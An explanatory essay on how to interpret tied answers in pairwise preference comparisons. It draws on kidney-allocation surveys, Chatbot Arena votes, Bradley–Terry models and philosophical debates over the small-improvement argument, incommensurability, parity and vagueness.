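# What a tied comparison means: equality, uncertainty, incomparability or parity

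## What a tied answer records and the readings it allows

In a pairwise comparison, a person, the judge, is asked which of two options is better. Economists, psychologists and engineers collect many such answers and use them to estimate how much the judge values each option. Sometimes the judge picks neither and instead presses a button marked "tie", writes "no preference" or asks for a coin flip. A *tied label* is the answer recorded in such a case, and its meaning depends on why the judge gave it.

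McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, put people in this position by asking them who should receive a kidney. Two patients need a transplant, but only one kidney is available, and the participant knows each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Suppose Patient A is 32 and has no dependents, Patient B is 55 and has two, and neither drinks. Some participants could choose A, choose B, or answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". If a participant chooses the coin flip, any of the following might be true.

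- The two patients' claims are *equally good*: exactly the same in value, so that any improvement to one, however slight, would make it the stronger.
- One claim is stronger, but by less than the judge's *discrimination threshold*, the smallest difference in value that she can detect.
- One claim is stronger, and she would see it if she knew more, for instance how long each patient would live with the new kidney.
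- The claims are *incomparable*: no positive value relation of any kind holds between them. A relation is positive, as Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains it, if it describes how things are and not merely how they are not. "Better than" is positive and "not better than" isn't.
- The claims are *on a par*: comparable, but neither better, worse nor equally good. This is a fourth relation that Ruth Chang herself proposed.
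- The comparison is *vague*: it is neither true nor false that A's claim is better, much as some men are borderline bald and no count of hairs will settle the matter.

### Ties with other causes

A judge can also decline to choose for reasons that have little to do with how the options compare. McElfresh and colleagues collect several from psychology and economics. Consumers may choose nothing if they don't like any product enough. People who face two very attractive options sometimes avoid choosing because the choice would be painful. In moral cases, people often do not want to "play god" and would rather leave the responsibility to someone or something else. They may therefore choose to flip a coin even when one patient's claim is plainly stronger.

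Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, assume that a visitor votes "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below the quality she will accept, regardless of the gap between the two. That threshold also seems to move. Across 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on a mean of 17.1%, while the share of plain ties did not change. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) records that "both are bad" votes are labelled "tie (bothbad)" in the public data. An analyst who merges them with plain ties combines judgments of how the answers compare with judgments that neither is good enough.

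Even a plain tie between two answers may be poor evidence that the models behind them are equally able. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 Arena queries and found draws more common on the easiest queries (a risk ratio of 1.37) and the most objective ones (1.35). How close the two models' ratings were hardly mattered. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), by contrast, reports more ties between closely matched models, with a median tie rate of 21.1% for those pairs and 11.4% across well-sampled pairs. The analyses measure closeness differently and probably also differ in what they count as a tie. Draws make up 30–40% of the battles that Tang and colleagues used, which suggests that they include "both are bad" votes. Either way, two models can give equally good, correct answers to an easy question even when one model is much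 better overall.

Survey designers can also word the tie option so that it states a reason for the tie. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) replaced "flip a coin" with four alternatives: both patients deserve the kidney, neither deserves it, they are too similar, or the judge needs more information. The language models they tested rarely picked any of these, though for some models the wording affected how often. The wording matters with human judges because someone who thinks that two very different patients both deserve the kidney cannot honestly choose "too similar".

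### Value, attitude and behavior

Equality between two patients' claims is a fact about the claims, if there are such facts. *Indifference* is the judge's attitude when she ranks the two exactly level. *Indecision* is her behavior when she does not choose, whatever the cause. A judge can be indifferent between claims of unequal value because she has misjudged one of them. An indifferent judge will still choose if the survey requires a choice, and a judge who is far from indifferent may ask for a coin toss to avoid responsibility.

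Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, draw a similar distinction in a formal model of a judge who holds several priorities at once. They call her state indifference if none of her priorities gives meaningful evidence for either option, as when a runaway trolley will spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. They call it conflict if strong priorities favor opposite options, as with her mother on one track and a thousand people on the other. Both states are hidden, and in either one she may report a tie, pick at random, or fall back on a habitual bias.

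A common shortcut infers value directly from behavior by counting each tied label as half a vote for each side. McElfresh and colleagues use an example with sixteen imaginary voters to show that this can change the winner. When the voters must choose, ten vote for X and six for Y. When they may decline to choose, four vote for X, five vote for Y, and seven select the tie. Splitting the seven ties evenly gives Y the win by 8.5 to 7.5.

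Their pilot survey of 15 kidney questions found a discrepancy in real answers too. The 60 people who had to choose gave the more popular patient in each question 751 of 900 votes, or 83%. Among the 62 who could ask for a coin flip, that patient received 89% of the votes if the 275 coin flips are left out, and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each side. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of counting (p < 0.01). If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the more popular patient had those people been forced to choose. Picking at random between equal options would not produce that share, so at least some of the people who asked for the coin seem to have leaned toward one patient.

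### From answers to numbers

Preference theorists start from a *preference relation*, written a ≿ b, which holds when the judge likes a at least as much as b. Hamadi and Kaci (2019), in *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures*, define the rest from it:

- The judge strictly prefers a to b if a ≿ b holds and b ≿ a does not.
- She is indifferent if both hold.
- If neither holds, she has no ranking of the pair. Hamadi and Kaci call the two options incomparable, though "unranked" avoids a clash with the philosophers' word.

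Preferences are *complete* if they rank every pair of options, and *transitive* if a ≿ b and b ≿ c imply a ≿ c. If preferences have both properties and there are finitely many options, the options fall into ordered classes, and the judge is indifferent among the options in each class. Numbering these classes from least to most preferred gives a *single-number utility*, u. A preferred option gets a higher number, and two options get the same number exactly when the judge is indifferent between them.

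That scheme cannot represent an unranked pair, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal, and neither is right for such a pair. One remedy is to keep a set of utilities and prefer an option only when all of them agree. The word "complete" can also mislead. McElfresh and colleagues call preferences complete when the judge always gives exactly one of three responses, one of which is indecision, so even a judge who declines every comparison has complete preferences by their definition.

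Real judges contradict themselves, so analysts usually fit a model of probabilities. A standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

The win rate depends only on the difference between the utilities. If they are equal, a wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives a win rate of about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The formula has no outcome for a tie, so some analysts discard tied labels and others count each as half a win for both sides. Chatbot Arena's rating system, as Tang and colleagues describe it, treats a draw as a simultaneous win and loss, which narrows the gap between the two chatbots' ratings. Flanigan and Si show that models of this family treat every kind of indecision as noise between decisive answers, so they cannot distinguish indifference from conflict.

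Very different crowds can produce a fitted probability of one half. Suppose all 100 judges in one crowd press "tie", while in another 50 firmly choose a and 50 firmly choose b. If ties count as half wins, Bradley–Terry gives u(a) = u(b) in both cases. If a then improved very slightly, all 100 judges in the first crowd should switch to a, provided their ties were correct judgments of exact equality. In the divided crowd, perhaps nobody would change their choice.

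*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a canonical interpretation of the model in which each annotator answers deterministically from her own biased valuation, and chance enters only because the analyst draws annotators at random. A probability of one half then measures disagreement within a divided crowd, and no annotator need be undecided. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers alone, however many, cannot identify the mixture of preferences in a varied population. Identifying it requires judges to rank three or more options.

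### Two confusing words, and the respect of comparison

Philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in several ways. Chang reserves "incommensurable" for abstract values that have no common unit of measurement. One thing that bears such values may still be clearly better than another, even if nobody can say by how many units. Joseph Raz uses the two words interchangeably. The 2007 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* called values such as liberty and equality incommensurable, and options incomparable when neither seems at least as good as the other.

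The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in June (Andersson and Hsieh 2025), defines the terms differently, and its usage is the most convenient for sorting ties. Two options are *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. They are *incomparable* only when no positive value relation holds between them. Options on a par are then incommensurable but not incomparable. If there is no fourth relation beyond better, worse and equally good, the two words apply to the same cases. A vague comparison fits neither term, because incommensurability requires it to be false that either option is better, and in a vague comparison that is neither true nor false.

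All these relations hold with respect to some consideration V, called the *covering consideration*, so comparison is a three-place relation between a, b and V. In Chang's example, two paintings may be incomparable in beauty but comparable in market value. Philosophers call items noncomparable when V does not apply to them at all, as tastiness does not apply to the number four or the color blue. A tied label for such items shows only that the question was a bad one.

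"Who should receive the kidney?" does not specify the covering consideration, and judges supply their own. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study with 20 members of the US public, most participants thought that years on the waiting list mattered, but for different reasons. Some took the years as a sign of urgency, some took them as a measure of time spent suffering, and some thought it fair to serve the longest-waiting first. A participant who cannot separate two patients on overall merit might immediately rank them on urgency.

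Some philosophers, including James Griffin and Raz, hold that "value" alone can be the respect in which things are compared, so that human life outranks a good dinner. Chang disagrees, giving the counterexample of an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals. Chang argues that the doctor has not measured the values wrongly, because what matters in her situation is a balance among several of them. Whoever is right, a survey designer does well to state the respect in the question, because two judges who give the same tied label may otherwise have compared the items in different respects.

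### What each reading predicts

The readings lead to different predictions about what happens when the comparison is followed up. A follow-up can improve one option slightly to see whether the tie breaks (the small-improvement test), give the judge more information, or repeat the question. Repetition is informative because hard comparisons tend to get unstable answers. Boerstler and colleagues, whose earlier work supplied two of the kidney comparisons in the interview study, found that many people changed their judgment when they saw the same scenario at different times. This instability was associated with how difficult people found the scenario.

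The entries below are predictions from the definitions, not findings. They assume an honest judge who keeps to one covering consideration and can still answer "tie". The predictions for incomparability and parity are the same both when one option is slightly improved and when the judge learns more, so neither test can distinguish them.

| Reading of the tie | One option gets slightly better | The judge learns more | The judge answers again |
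|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | The tie breaks in favor of the improved option | The tie stands if she already judged the value correctly | Tie again |
| Difference too small to notice | The tie usually stands; enough small improvements break it | The tie breaks only if she gains a finer way of telling the options apart | Mostly a tie; forced choices lean toward the better option |
| Missing knowledge | The tie often stands, since the gain is small beside what she does not know | The tie breaks once she learns the relevant facts | Tie again until her information or her guess changes |
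| Incomparable | The tie stands, whichever option improves | The tie stands | Tie again; forced choices follow no ranking of value |
| On a par | The tie stands, whichever option improves | The tie stands | Tie again, or a lasting commitment to one option |
| Vague | The tie usually stands, since it may still be unsettled whether the improved option is better | The tie stands unless she sharpens the criterion | Answers may waver |
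| Both options too poor | The tie stands unless one option now meets her standard | The tie breaks if one option proves acceptable after all | The answer changes if her standard has moved |
| Unwilling to take responsibility | The tie stands | The tie stands | Tie again for as long as the responsibility is hers |

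## Checking whether tied options are equal by improving one of them

The small-improvement test checks whether a tied label means equality. If two options are equally good, even a slight improvement to one should break the tie. The test requires one new option, the improved version, and two new questions.

1. Start with two options, A and B, that the judge has tied.
2. Make A+, a copy of A that is slightly better in one respect and the same in all others.
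3. Ask the judge to compare A+ with A. If she doesn't prefer A+, the change is no improvement in her eyes, and the analyst has to find another.
4. Ask her to compare A+ with B, keeping the covering consideration the same and leaving "tie" among the possible answers.

If she picks A+ over B, the improvement has broken the tie. If she again picks neither, she cannot have ranked A and B exactly equal, provided she is answering honestly and her preferences are transitive.

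To see why, suppose she ranks A and B equally, so that A ≿ B and B ≿ A, and strictly prefers A+ to A. Since A+ ≿ A and A ≿ B, transitivity gives A+ ≿ B. If B ≿ A+ were also true, then A ≿ B and B ≿ A+ would give A ≿ A+, which contradicts her strict preference for A+ over A. So she must strictly prefer A+ to B, however small the improvement. For example, if A and B both have a utility of 70 and A+ has 70.1, she prefers A+ to B.

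In an invented example, Nadia has two job offers. Job A, at a freight company, pays $62,000 with 4 weeks of holiday. Job B, at a school, pays $54,000 with 12 weeks. She says that neither is better for her overall. An analyst then raises the pay in job A to $62,600. Nadia readily prefers this to the original job A, since only the pay has changed, but she still says that neither the improved job A nor job B is better. She gives the same answer at $63,200, and at $63,800 she picks job A.

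Nadia has now tied job B with three versions of job A, each of which she likes more than the last. At most one of the three can be exactly as good as job B, because any two versions equal to job B would also be equal to each other. So at least two of her three ties mean something other than "equal", even if she has made a mistake somewhere.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use the same reasoning to argue that some options are incommensurable. Their claim is about how the options really compare in value, which goes beyond how a judge ranks them. The argument has four premises:

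1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.

If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, by premises 2 and 4. But by premise 3 it is not, so A and B are not equally good. Premise 1 rules out A being better or worse than B.

In Joseph Raz's example, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Derek Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The novelist is neither better nor worse than one of the poets, and the other poet slightly outdoes that one. Parfit held that the stronger poet still need not be better than the novelist. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability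 and Vagueness*, adapts Chang's comparison of Mozart and Michelangelo by imagining that Mozart lived a little longer and wrote another Requiem and a couple of operas. This Mozart would be a better artist than the actual one, but perhaps still no better than Michelangelo.

The argument was originally about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In 1974 Ronald de Sousa described a woman who has no preference between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so the axioms of preference require her to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she doesn't. De Sousa concluded that the alternatives were incomparable. Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Raz all put forward versions about value in the mid-1980s, and Chang gave the argument its present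 name in 2002.

### Is it true that neither option is better?

Premise 2 is usually safe, because the analyst builds A+ to make it true. Premises 1 and 3 are riskier, because a judge who finds no good reason to rank A above B may lack support for any verdict, including the verdict that A is not better. Chang raised this worry herself. As Rabinowicz quotes her, the argument is most plausible for options that differ greatly in kind, but these are also the hardest to compare, so perhaps we can rationally judge only that we are uncertain. The legal philosopher Donald Regan held that a fully rational person would never assert premises 1, 2 and 3 together, and would say only that she doesn't know how A and B compare.

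If Regan is right about Nadia, job A may be slightly better or slightly worse for her than job B, or the two may even be exactly equal. If they are equal, the extra $600 makes the freight job better, and she has failed to see it.

Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* gives anyone who accepts premise 1 a reason to accept premise 3. In his example, Katie, who lives in Sweden, is choosing between an exciting, expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. She judges neither better overall. If the Churchill trip cost 5 kronor more (about 50 euro cents), it would be odd for so small a sum to settle the comparison between holidays that differ in so many ways. And if Katie had considered the more expensive Churchill trip first, she would have judged it the same way she judged the original.

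This is a good reason to treat the two comparisons alike, but Regan can accept it and say that Katie is uncertain both times. Elson's point shows that her second answer is as well founded as her first, but not how well founded the first one was.

### Could the comparison be vague?

Another objection applies even if the judge knows everything relevant about the options. Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by vague terms such as "better than". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wasserman, Klocksiem and Gustafsson among others who argue that the small improvement argument does not rule out vagueness.

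For example, suppose that only pay and holidays matter to Nadia, and that a week of holiday is worth between $800 and $1,200 to her, but there is no fact about where in that range its value lies. Job B offers eight more weeks of holiday and $8,000 less pay.

| Value of a week's holiday | Eight extra weeks in job B | Job A ($8,000 more pay) | Job A+ ($8,600 more pay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $6,400 | better than B | better than B |
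| $1,000 | $8,000 | equal to B | better than B |
| $1,200 | $9,600 | worse than B | worse than B |

Each row is an acceptable way of making "better job" precise. Job A+ is better than job B in some rows and worse in another, so it is neither true nor false that A+ is better. Premise 3 requires it to be false, so premise 3 is not true. In every row, though, one of the three ordinary relations holds between A and B, and in the row where they are equal, A+ is better than B, as equality requires. Rabinowicz makes the general point that three claims can all be true together: it is indeterminate whether A and B are equally good, it is determinate that A+ is better than A, and it is indeterminate whether A+ is better than B. All three are also compatible with A and B being commensurable.

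On these figures, the tie would last until the pay rise passed $1,600, which fits Nadia's answers. But her answers would fit just as well if a week's holiday had one definite value to her and she did not know it.

### Giving up transitivity instead

Premise 4 gets less attention than the others. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, shows that a defender of complete preferences can use the other premises to argue against transitivity. The defender keeps premises 1 to 3, stated as claims about what a rational person prefers, and assumes that this person's preferences are complete. Since she prefers neither A nor B, she must be indifferent between them. But she prefers A+ to A and does not prefer A+ to B, so her preferences are not transitive. The hard case itself shows only that she cannot have these three attitudes and also have preferences that are both complete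 and transitive. It does not settle whether to reject completeness, transitivity or one of the attitudes.

Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, say that the argument doesn't need transitivity, because ordinary logic lets anyone who writes "A = B" substitute A for B. Raleigh replies that the equals sign here means that A and B are equally good, or that the judge is indifferent between them, not that they are the same thing. To treat equally good things as interchangeable in every comparison is already to assume the kind of transitivity in dispute.

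The usual independent argument for transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option she started with and less money. Several philosophers reply that she can foresee this and refuse to trade. Raleigh adds that money-pump arguments for transitivity presuppose completeness, so they give no reason to prefer either principle to the other. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend completeness, arguing from the way comparative words work in language that one of any two things must be at least as good as the other. Raleigh has a weak intuition in favor of transitivity, and the economist Robert Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory.

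For claims about value, premise 4 seems very secure. Rabinowicz calls it a conceptual truth, and if "equally good" means exactly the same in value, it is hard to see how a third thing could be better than one of the pair and not the other. Denying it requires agreeing with the philosopher Larry Temkin that an option has value only relative to what it is being compared with. For preferences, Raleigh's point is stronger, since a real judge's preferences may well be intransitive. But this makes little practical difference to an analyst who wants a single-number utility. Whether Nadia's preferences are incomplete or intransitive, no set of numbers can make A and A+ both equal to B and also make A+ higher than A.

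Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza object to using the argument against the requirement that preferences be complete. They claim that its two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. Erik Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that changing one of the premises removes the conflict. Even if Carlson's repair works, it does not address vagueness or Regan's doubt about whether the judge knows what she claims to know.

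### Running the test on real people

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tried the test on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One group compared careers at two law firms that differed only in name. Of the 92 people who said that neither was better, 78 switched to one firm when it offered two extra holidays, and 9 kept the tie. Another group compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist. Of the 42 people who rated these as tied, 33 kept the tie when the legal career came with two extra holidays. The test therefore distinguishes a pair that looks equal from one that doesn't, at least across a group.

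It worked less well for individuals. Of the 33 people whose tie survived, only 20 then said that a legal career with the extra holidays was better than the same career without them. The other 13 said that neither was better, so they failed step 3 and their surviving ties are no evidence against equality. Messerli and Reuter suggest that some of them may have thought two holidays too few to matter, some may have repeated their earlier answer from inattention or boredom, and others may have seen that a different answer would conflict with what they had already said.

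Reuter and Messerli's next experiments suggest that the earlier answers were a large part of the problem. They asked people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank, and then offered a 5% discount on one of them. Of the people who still could not rank the two, few then said that the discounted drink or event was better than the identical one at full price. When a separate group answered only that last question, nearly everyone said the discounted one was better.

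| Choice | Said A+ was better than A, after two ties | Said A+ was better than A, asked only this |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 6 of 21 (29%) | 85% |
| Events | 3 of 14 (21%) | 91% |
| Courses of study | 17 of 29 (59%) | 89% |

It is hard to believe that most people are indifferent to a free discount on a drink. More likely, after saying "neither" twice, they say it a third time out of habit. The same habit can lead people to keep reporting a tie in step 4, where it would look like evidence against equality. An analyst can reduce this risk by asking about A+ and A first, putting unrelated questions between the comparisons, or giving them to the judge on different days. The wording also matters, because people who name two drinks for which they "could not tell" which is better have reported uncertainty, while premise 1 needs a judgment that neither is better.

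Reuter and Messerli attribute the higher figure for courses of study to the importance of the decision. But 5% off a degree is also far more money than 5% off a drink. They tried to isolate importance by asking participants to compare living in two countries, for either one year or 25, with an extra dollar a week in one of them. Among those who still considered the countries tied despite the extra dollar, 33% in the one-year group and 52% in the 25-year group said that it made that country a better place to live than it was without the dollar. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.084), and the dollar adds up to $52 over one year and $1,300 over 25. So the size of the improvement may explain the result just as well as importance does.

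The judge will ignore an improvement that is too small, and one that is too large will break ties between options that were never equal. Messerli and Reuter asked 71 people who had tied careers in law and architecture how many extra days of holiday would make them choose one of the two. The average was about 9 days, with a standard deviation of about 6. An offer of two days would leave most of those ties in place and an offer of twenty would break nearly all of them, so neither result would be very informative on its own. People differ so widely that no fixed improvement is small for everyone. It is better to start, as with Nadia, from the smallest change that the judge herself counts as an improvement, and increase it in steps until the tie breaks.

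An improvement can also change what kind of option the judge takes A to be. An analyst might slightly strengthen the case of the 32-year-old kidney patient without dependents by making her 31. If the analyst gives her a young child instead, many judges will treat hers as a different kind of case. Step 3 does not catch this mistake, because those judges will certainly rank the parent above the otherwise identical patient without children. A discount on a course can make it seem worse, if the judge takes the discount as a sign that the course is struggling to fill its places. It is safest to change an amount that the option already has, such as salary or distance, and to state that everything else stays the same.

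### What each result allows an analyst to conclude

A broken tie is compatible with equality but doesn't establish it. If Nadia had chosen the freight job at $62,600, she might have thought the original jobs exactly equal, or the school job better by less than $600. If she also preferred the school job, improved by $600, to the original freight job, then any advantage of the original freight job would also be less than $600. If both ties break, and the jobs are comparable in the ordinary way, their values differ by less than $600, and an analyst can usually give them the same number without much harm. Even then, the jobs could in principle be incommensurable. Raz called an improvement that fails to break the tie "the mark of incommensurability", but he allowed that two options could lack this mark and still be incommensurable, even though everything better than one of them is better than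 the other.

A tie that survives the improvement is stronger evidence, provided that the judge also prefers A+ to A and has not merely repeated her earlier answer. It shows that she does not rank A and B exactly level, unless her preferences are intransitive. An analyst should then not give A and B the same utility just because she called them tied. The surviving tie shows that the options themselves are unequal in value only if her answers are true as well as sincere. For example, Nadia may notice a $600 difference in pay between two otherwise identical freight jobs but miss it when comparing a job with more pay to one with more holiday. Or she may have no idea yet whether she would enjoy working in a school.

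## Ruling out unnoticed differences and missing knowledge

One of Nadia's two jobs could still be better for her, either by too little for her to notice or for reasons she does not yet know.

### Differences too small to notice

Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) describes someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. This person compares 401 cups whose sugar rises from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. Nobody can taste a hundredth of a cube, so the person will tie every cup with the next. If "tied with" were transitive, the first cup would also tie with the last. But the person prefers the first cup to the last, so "tied with" isn't transitive.

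Luce, like most economists, calls these ties indifference. But neighboring cups may not be equally good for the drinker. More sugar may make each cup slightly worse for her, by an amount she can't detect.

A simple model of the drinker has a utility u for each cup and a discrimination threshold τ, which is a positive number:

a beats b if and only if u(a) − u(b) > τ

If neither cup beats the other, she reports a tie. Suppose each extra cube lowers a cup's utility by 1 and τ is 0.5. A cup with 1 cube then ties with a cup with 1.4 cubes, which ties with a cup with 1.8, but the 1-cube cup beats the 1.8-cube cup.

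Luce's name for a preference relation of this kind is a *semiorder*. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, gives the conditions by which Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes defined it. No option beats itself, and for any options w, x, y and z:

- If w beats x and y beats z, then w beats z or y beats x.
- If w beats x and x beats y, then w beats z or z beats y.

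Scott and Suppes proved that a judge's answers about finitely many options meet these conditions exactly when some utility function with a single threshold reproduces them all. An analyst can therefore rule out a single threshold by finding answers that violate one of the conditions, without estimating utilities.

A single tie that survives an improvement doesn't violate either of them. Suppose job A is worth $0 to the judge, job B is worth $300, and A+, an improved version of A, is worth $600. Suppose also that her threshold for noticing a difference is $500. She prefers A+ to A because the $600 difference exceeds her threshold. But A is only $300 below B and A+ is only $300 above it, so she notices neither difference and both jobs tie with B.

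### Improving both options

To rule out a threshold, the analyst can use the two-sided improvement test, which runs the small-improvement test on each option. The judge compares A+ with B, as before, and then compares A with B+, a slightly better version of B.

Suppose she prefers each improved option to its original but reports a tie in both of these comparisons. If she had a single threshold, two things would follow.

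- A+ beats A, so u(A+) > u(A) + τ. A+ does not beat B, so u(A+) ≤ u(B) + τ. Together these give u(A) < u(B).
- B+ beats B, so u(B+) > u(B) + τ. B+ does not beat A, so u(B+) ≤ u(A) + τ. Together these give u(B) < u(A).

So u(A) − u(B) would have to be both negative and positive, which is impossible. The threshold cancels out of both lines, so the proof works for a threshold of any size. The answers violate Scott and Suppes's first condition, with A+, A, B+ and B in place of w, x, y and z.

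If only one of the ties survives, a threshold remains possible, and the result shows which of the original two options is better, even though the judge could not tell. By the first line of the proof, if A+ beats A but ties with B, then B is worth more than A.

Nadia has already tied the freight job at $62,600 with the school job at $54,000. The analyst now raises the school job's pay to $54,600. Nadia prefers this to the old salary, but she still ties it with the freight job at $62,000. No single threshold for noticing differences can reproduce these answers.

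Her earlier answers were enough to rule out a single threshold. She preferred the freight job at $63,200 to the one at $62,600, and that one to the one at $62,000. By the second condition, she should also have preferred either the $63,200 job to the school job or the school job to the $62,000 job, but she had neither preference. Her threshold could still differ from option to option. She may have a precise idea of what a freight job is worth to her and only a rough idea of what the school job is worth.

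Peter Fishburn's *interval orders* allow for this. Each option gets an interval of values instead of one number, and one option beats another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. Fishburn developed the idea in *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals*, and his survey *Intransitive Indifference in Preference Theory* (1970) discusses ties of this general kind in consumer choice, expected utility and social choice.

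Unequal intervals can explain Nadia's first answers, but not why she doesn't tie the school job with the same job at higher pay. If the four freight jobs are at exactly $0, $600, $1,200 and $1,800, and the school job occupies the interval from $0 to $1,500, the first three freight jobs tie with the school job and the fourth beats it, as she answered. But a $600 raise moves the school job's interval only to $600–$2,100, which overlaps the old one, so she would have to tie the school job with and without the raise.

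No other choice of intervals would help. If A+ beats A but not B, the bottom of A+'s interval is above the top of A's and no higher than the top of B's, so A's top is below B's. If B+ also beats B but not A, the same reasoning puts B's top below A's, which is a contradiction. Fishburn's interval orders are exactly the relations in which this pattern never occurs. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) uses much the same proof as part of its case against representing values by intervals.

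When the judges are real people, seeing the pattern once is weak evidence, because habit or a slip on a single question can produce it. Psychologists therefore usually define a threshold statistically, as the smallest difference that a person detects in a fixed share of trials, typically 75%. An analyst can get firmer evidence by repeating the questions or by fitting a statistical model that includes a threshold to all the answers together.

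### When some pairs are harder to compare

The two-sided test rules out a threshold that depends only on the judge or on each option separately, but not one that depends on the pair being compared. For example, Nadia can compare two freight jobs by salary, but to compare a freight job with a school job she has to weigh pay against holiday.

In *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity*, Koida (2021) notes that much of the literature expects nontransitive ties to be more common when the options have conflicting advantages than when one is better in every respect. Koida's model therefore lets the smallest noticeable difference depend on the direction in which the options differ.

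Suppose the original freight job is worth $0 to Nadia and the original school job $200. She notices any difference above $100 between two versions of the same job, but only differences above $1,000 between a freight job and a school job. She will notice a $600 raise in either job, but she will tie the improved freight job with the original school job, which is worth $400 less, and the improved school job with the original freight job, which is worth $800 less. These figures also fit her other answers, including her choice of the freight job at $63,800. The proof no longer applies, because it requires the same threshold in all four comparisons.

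*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a statistical version of this idea. In its models, the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference in utility divided by a distance between the options. The same modest difference in utility therefore produces nearly unanimous choices when the options are similar and choices close to chance when they are very dissimilar. Several standard models of choice belong to this class, including nested logit and elimination by aspects.

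Observed choices can still contradict such models. Roughly, if a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a must beat c at least as often as a beats b or b beats c, whichever is less frequent. He and Natenzon prove that a slightly stronger form of this condition is the only restriction the models place on choices. To check it, the analyst needs at least three options and many repeated choices between them, so a few tied labels are not enough.

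### When the judge does not know which option is better

Missing knowledge can produce the same pattern. Nadia has no idea how much she would enjoy working in a school. This doesn't matter when she compares the school job with the same job at higher pay, because she would enjoy both equally, but it matters whenever she compares the school job with a freight job.

Suppose she thinks each of the original jobs is equally likely to be the better one. Her uncertainty about the difference in value follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of $1,250, and she says one job is better only if she is at least 90% sure.

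| Comparison | How sure she is that the first job is better | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Freight at $62,600 and freight at $62,000 | 100% | The better-paid job |
| School at $54,600 and school at $54,000 | 100% | The better-paid job |
| Freight at $62,600 and school at $54,000 | 68% | Tie |
| School at $54,600 and freight at $62,000 | 68% | Tie |
| Freight at $63,200 and school at $54,000 | 83% | Tie |
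| Freight at $63,800 and school at $54,000 | 93% | Freight |

These figures reproduce all of Nadia's answers, even though she regards an exact tie as practically impossible.

Ignorance explains Nadia's two-sided tie only if she wants to be fairly sure before she names a winner, as the 90% rule assumes. If she went by her best guess, she would choose the freight job at $62,600 over the school job, because she thinks it 68% likely to be better. An analyst can test whether ignorance explains the tie by asking which job she would take given what she knows now, instead of which job is better. If she still ties both pairs, uncertainty about the facts is not a full explanation. She may also lack a settled ranking of the two uncertain prospects, or she may find this choice hard too and make the same kind of error when she answers.

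### Is every hard comparison a case of ignorance?

Some philosophers think that apparent incommensurability generally comes from ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Forrester (2022) for the view that two comparable options may seem incommensurable only because of limits on what we can know. With more knowledge, we might be able to rank them and even say how much better one is, but that knowledge may be difficult or impossible to get.

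Regan defends full comparability, the view that, of any two valuable things, either one is better or they are equally good. The encyclopedia groups him with philosophers who hold that our concepts or our language rule out incommensurability. If they are right, a judge who cannot rank two options must not know how they compare. The weak point is full comparability itself, which a judge's tie can't support because she would give the same answer if the options were incommensurable.

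Epistemicism, a theory of vague words that Roy Sorensen and Timothy Williamson defend, leads toward a similar conclusion. Epistemicists hold that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, although nobody can ever know what it is. In the earlier version of Nadia's case, there was no fact about where the value of a week's holiday lay between $800 and $1,200. An epistemicist would say that it has an exact value, perhaps $1,043. The school job's eight extra weeks would then be worth $8,344, compared with the freight job's extra $8,000 in pay. The school job would be better by $344, and a $600 raise in the freight job would make that job better. Nadia could not know either fact, however carefully she thought about the jobs.

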